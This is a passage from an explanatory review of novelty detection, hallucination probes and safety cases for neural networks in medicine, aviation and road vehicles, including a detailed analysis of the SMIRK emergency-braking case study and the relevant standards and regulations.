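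A model's readiness to refuse can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate at maximum effort fell from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI model and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra's was worse, at 59%. An engineer who relies on a model's refusals would have to retest them after every update.

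### Detectors that read the model's activations

A monitor can also bypass the model's decision about whether to answer. One such monitor is a probe, a small classifier, often linear, that reads the activations while the model writes. Researchers usually train it on answers labeled right or wrong, which makes it a failure detector, like the monitors for image networks that learn from past mistakes. *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes a variant that learns to predict semantic entropy from a single run instead of several sampled answers.

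Probes can fail when the subject changes. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested several on Llama models. Simple linear probes often matched or beat more complex methods, but both performed close to chance on questions from outside their training data, even when those questions had a similar structure. The detectors had probably learned cues specific to a dataset or task instead of a general sign of error. A probe trained on cardiology questions may therefore be unreliable on questions about a new drug, which is when a hospital would need it most. In that case, the probe would need its own novelty check.

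A more recent method, from *Grounding Probes* (2026), uses a separate "observer" model to process the finished answer. A probe on the observer's activations then predicts whether the source text supports the answer, so the method works even without access to the internals of the model that wrote it. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from supplied documents, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 when the researchers pooled all the tasks, but 0.859 when they averaged the scores from each task.

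The pooled figure is higher partly because unsupported statements are more common in some tasks than in others. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries and 50 of 100 answers to questions contain an unsupported statement. A detector that uses only the task, giving every answer the same high risk score and every summary the same low one, has a pooled AUROC of 0.74 but an AUROC of 0.5 within each task.

The probes did not need training answers from the model being tested, according to experiments that held back some training data. But the training and test answers came from the same collection and followed the same labeling rules, so a good score could partly reflect those rules, as the paper acknowledges. Each probe also works with only one observer model, though preparing the activations for another takes less than an hour on a single processor.

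Detecting an error does not supply the right answer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect hallucinations, but that pushing activations in the direction the probes identified did not correct them. Ferrando and colleagues did make a model refuse by changing its activations, but the results are compatible because refusing does not require the missing fact. For the new drug, a system could use the alarm to withhold the dose and send the doctor to the official prescribing information.

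## What do safety standards and working systems require?

Before selling an aircraft or car that relies on a neural network, a company generally has to show that the system is acceptably safe. Developers often do this with a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence such as test results, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Test results are evidence only for conditions like those tested, so the argument must also cover what happens when conditions change.

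### How a novelty check enters a safety case

Suppose a braking system that uses a neural network runs for 3,000 hours of daytime tests without a failure. If its probability of failing in any given hour were 0.001, it would have only a 5% chance of running this long without a failure. The engineers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its hourly probability of failure in daytime is below 0.001. The tests don't show how it performs at night, when the network might fail every hour.

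A monitor can limit the damage if the system has a fallback that is always safe. The worst case is then

probability of failure in an hour ≤ (1 − u) × r + u × m

where u is the share of operating hours outside the tested conditions, r is the limit from the tests, and m is the share of those outside hours that the monitor fails to detect. If 10% of driving takes place at night and there is no monitor, m is 1 and the limit is about 0.1. With a monitor that misses 5% of the night hours, it falls to 0.0059.

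Most of that remaining 0.0059 comes from the monitor's misses, so the engineers now need evidence about the monitor as well as the network. They can measure m for night driving with night recordings, but they have no data to measure it for conditions that nobody has foreseen.

Inputs can also fall outside the evidence for different reasons. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a network that reads traffic signs for the European market. The table adds a monitor that could plausibly detect each problem:

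| Where the input lies | Example | Possible monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the operational design domain | A Chinese sign | A rule about location, or a novelty check |
| Inside the domain, but barely covered by the training data | A rare European sign | A novelty check |
| Inside the domain and the training data, but not learned | A European sign that the network failed to learn | Softmax confidence, or a monitor trained on errors |

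A rule about location would accept the rare European sign, because the car is still in Europe. A perfect novelty check would accept the sign the network failed to learn, because that sign is in the training data. A developer who must cover all three cases therefore needs more than one kind of monitor.

The network might read the Chinese sign correctly, but Hodge and colleagues stress that the safety case cannot guarantee it. An alarm from a novelty check means that the safety case's evidence may no longer apply, whether or not the network's answer is wrong. This is a reason to have a novelty check even if it catches few errors.

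The same reasoning can lead to pointless alarms. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, its input is novel, but ceiling color has no bearing on collisions. Too many such alarms slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend specifying a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

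A safety case is also stronger if the monitor does not share the network's weaknesses. Hodge and colleagues distinguish "filters", which are part of the network, from "wrappers", which are separate algorithms around it. Filters such as softmax confidence need less computation, but their performance depends closely on the network's. Wrappers can provide an independent check, though developers often have to build them for one model.

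This criticism also applies to native estimates that take more computation, such as ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Hodge and colleagues consider these two methods inadequate for most safety-critical uses during operation, but accept them for testing before deployment and for systems with a low safety integrity level, a grade that reflects how much risk a safety function must remove. They base this judgment on earlier research, not on a new experiment.

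Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, would rather not make a safety argument about the network at all. They prefer to let it run under the supervision of a monitor and a conventional controller, a form of run-time assurance. The developer then has to show that:

- the monitor detects when the system leaves its defined limits and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe
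- the conventional controller can then keep the system safe
- neither the network nor the monitor can cause the conventional controller to fail.

None of these claims mentions the training data. If a separate safety function already protects the system, a novel input that confuses the network causes an unnecessary intervention, which Winther and Fredriksen regard as a problem of reliability rather than safety. Their approach requires defining the limits without the network. This is easy for a robot that can compare its braking distance with a laser measurement, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that it is much harder when only a neural network can recognize the danger.

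### Aviation guidance

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes close to requiring an explicit novelty check. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, by Torens and Gupta (2025) of the German Aerospace Center, summarizes what certification guidance expects. The system must monitor environmental conditions during operation, and developers must check whether the operating conditions match the training distribution.

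Simple rules about light or weather could meet the first expectation. Softmax confidence alone would be weak evidence for the second, because it can be high on unfamiliar inputs. The network's own uncertainty estimate would be stronger evidence if it rises with distance from the training data, but the developer would have to show this for the network in question.

Torens and Gupta call the supervision "mandatory", but EASA's concept paper on machine learning is guidance rather than law. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean, treats out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation as distinct subjects, with separate sections in its safety assessment. It also discusses out-of-distribution detection in its main example, a system that detects other aircraft.

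A novelty check can only enforce a boundary that somebody has defined. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework gives developers limited guidance on defining this boundary, which requires translating assumptions about the whole aircraft into an operational design domain for its AI component. For example, if an aircraft may land "in daylight", an engineer has to decide whether this includes a low sun shining into the camera, and whether the training data contain enough images of it.

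EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it opened a public consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems. EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the specifications to each branch of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

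In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes robustness testing and performance monitoring. Performance monitoring is broader than novelty detection, since it could also mean tracking errors or confidence.

### Standards for road vehicles and other industries

Car makers have long used ISO 26262, a standard for hazards that arise when a component malfunctions. A neural network can cause an accident without malfunctioning, for example by failing to recognize an overturned truck. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards.

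*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. Developers test the system in scenarios they know to be hazardous and search for hazardous ones they do not yet know about. They then estimate how likely the remaining unknown scenarios are to cause harm. If the risk is too high, they have to change the system.

According to Borg and colleagues, the standard requires developers to deal with unknown scenarios and permits a novelty check as one way to do so. A developer could also restrict where the car may drive, or use the network's own uncertainty estimates if tests showed that they reduced the risk. Borg and colleagues point out that the developer must decide how to collect the evidence and must argue that it is sufficient.

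ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it addresses unsafe behavior caused by "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. This focus on outputs suits failure detection at least as well as novelty detection. The scope also mentions field monitoring from outside the vehicle, which can indirectly affect safety. A novelty check could support this monitoring by selecting unusual recordings for engineers to examine.

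ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety across industries. It is a technical report, so it can inform developers but cannot require them to add a novelty check or forbid them from relying on a network's confidence.

A US Senate bill, the *Stay in Your Lane Act*, would regulate operating conditions more directly. According to congress.wiki, manufacturers would have to define the operational design domain of each driving automation system, publish it, and ensure that the system does not operate outside it. In the traffic-sign example, this would cover a car that leaves Europe but not one that encounters a rare sign inside Europe. Manufacturers could often comply by using rules about location, road type and weather, without comparing images with the training data.

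### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and faults in the system or its environment. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness.

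Neither article specifically requires a novelty check or rules out using a network's own uncertainty estimates. Suppose a hospital's software shows a confidence score next to each diagnosis. The score could help a doctor notice doubtful results, but a developer who relied on it would need evidence that the score drops for the kinds of unfamiliar scans the hospital is likely to produce.

These duties do not yet apply, so there is no enforcement record to show how strictly regulators will interpret them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

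### SMIRK, a complete safety case

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that Swedish researchers and companies built to show what a full safety case for a neural network looks like. It runs only in a simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its operational design domain is deliberately limited to rural roads in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of documentation.

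The system works as follows:

1. The radar detects an object and calculates the time to a collision. If it is less than four seconds, the system examines the latest camera image.
2. An object detector looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder tries to reconstruct that part of the image. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, the system treats the object as novel and does not brake.
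4. A set of rules checks that the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If the detection passes, the car brakes at full power.

The team derived the novelty check from an analysis of two hazards. The driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but can do nothing to prevent the system from braking hard for something harmless, which the team calls ghost braking. The team therefore required the system to "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". Winther and Fredriksen suggest that radar and simple rules are enough to avoid collisions, but a car that braked for every object on its radar would cause ghost braking.

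Because the fallback is not to brake, a false alarm from the novelty check can leave a pedestrian unprotected. The team tested this on simulated people and on simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids, that stood in for novel objects. The training data contained three human figures and one shape, a cylinder. The developers tested the system on two other figures, and a separate team then verified it on three more. The table counts errors in images where the person or object was within 80 meters:

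| | Developers' test, no check | Developers' test, with check | Verification, no check | Verification, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections | 444 | 13 | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |

The novelty check rejected every shape that the detector had mistaken for a person. Without it, the system would have failed a requirement that allows at most 0.1 false detections per 100 images. The developers had set the detector's confidence threshold to meet this limit on the development data, but on the verification data the rate was 0.21 per 100. The novelty check reduced it to 0.015. The network's confidence alone had therefore given too little protection against unfamiliar shapes.

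In the developers' test, the check achieved this improvement with only 20 additional missed pedestrians. In the verification, it caused 2,762, or nine for every false detection it removed. These raw counts make the check look somewhat worse than it is, because about 97% of the images showed a pedestrian. It rejected 93% of the false detections and 1.8% of the correct ones.

The detailed results show whom the check rejected. The verification figures were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Across all distances, the number of images in which the system missed each of them was:

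| Figure | No check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses. The detector recognized him almost every time, but the autoencoder did not generalize to him, probably because the three figures in the training data wore ordinary clothes. SMIRK's operational design domain explicitly includes road workers. Like the rare European sign, the worker was inside the domain but missing from the training data, and here the novelty check made the system less safe.

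The team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but one of these results is doubtful. The written requirement is that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the system misses a pedestrian no more than once. Two or more misses occurred in 2.3% of sequences with the novelty check and in 0.13% without it. The 2.3% is within the 3% limit used in the results table but exceeds the 1% allowed by the written requirement.

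SMIRK also makes each false alarm more serious by treating an object as novel in every later image once the check has rejected it. A single bad image of a construction worker can therefore prevent braking altogether, even though the next image, a tenth of a second later, could have triggered the brakes without this rule.

Borg and colleagues also report gaps in the check. It works poorly at close range, where the training data contain few examples, so the system turns it off for objects less than 10 meters away. The team first applied the autoencoder to the whole image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But a small shape hardly changed the total reconstruction error, so they applied it to the area around the detected object instead. The final check is better at rejecting strange objects, but it does not examine the whole scene for signs that the car has left its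 operational design domain. Borg and colleagues expect future systems to combine both approaches.

In driving simulations, the complete system braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided 23 collisions. In the two collisions that occurred, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 meters from the car. In 13 further scenarios, the system never braked for a shape. Processing took at most 52 milliseconds, within the limit of 100.

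These results are limited because the simulated world contains only what the researchers added to it. The tests show that the novelty check can separate a few geometric shapes from people, but not how it would handle posters, statues or shadows on a real road. They also compare the detector with and without the check, but not with a stricter confidence threshold, which might have removed many of the false detections while missing fewer construction workers than the check did.

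### Evidence from real use

There is very little public evidence on how novelty checks perform in everyday use. In medicine, Gutbrod and colleagues ran their tests on real clinical images, but took them from existing collections. Mehrtens and colleagues tested images from clinics outside the training data, but they studied conformal prediction. Neither study followed a novelty check through a hospital's daily work, so they don't show how often it would interrupt doctors or how many harmful errors it would prevent.

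Such evidence would take a long time to collect. Suppose a hospital makes 10,000 scans a year, ten of which are novel, and the check misses one of the ten. The observed miss rate is 10%, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. To find the missed scan, experts would also have to review scans that the check accepted.

In aviation, the public evidence is mainly from demonstrations. Boeing's taxiing experiments included a check on camera images, and engineers have flight-tested a similar monitor for a network that detects people below a landing air taxi. These tests show that a monitor can run on an aircraft, but a few flights are not enough to show how often it would fail in service.

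Hodge and colleagues find only limited work on verifying novelty checks in safety-critical fields. Very few papers report how long a check takes to run, and even fewer consider the longest time it could take, although a warning is useless if it arrives after a car should have braked.

Legal risk may be one reason companies publish so little. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even for a system that exists only in a simulator. The team could publish the safety case only after adding disclaimers and removing most of the information about which partner contributed what.
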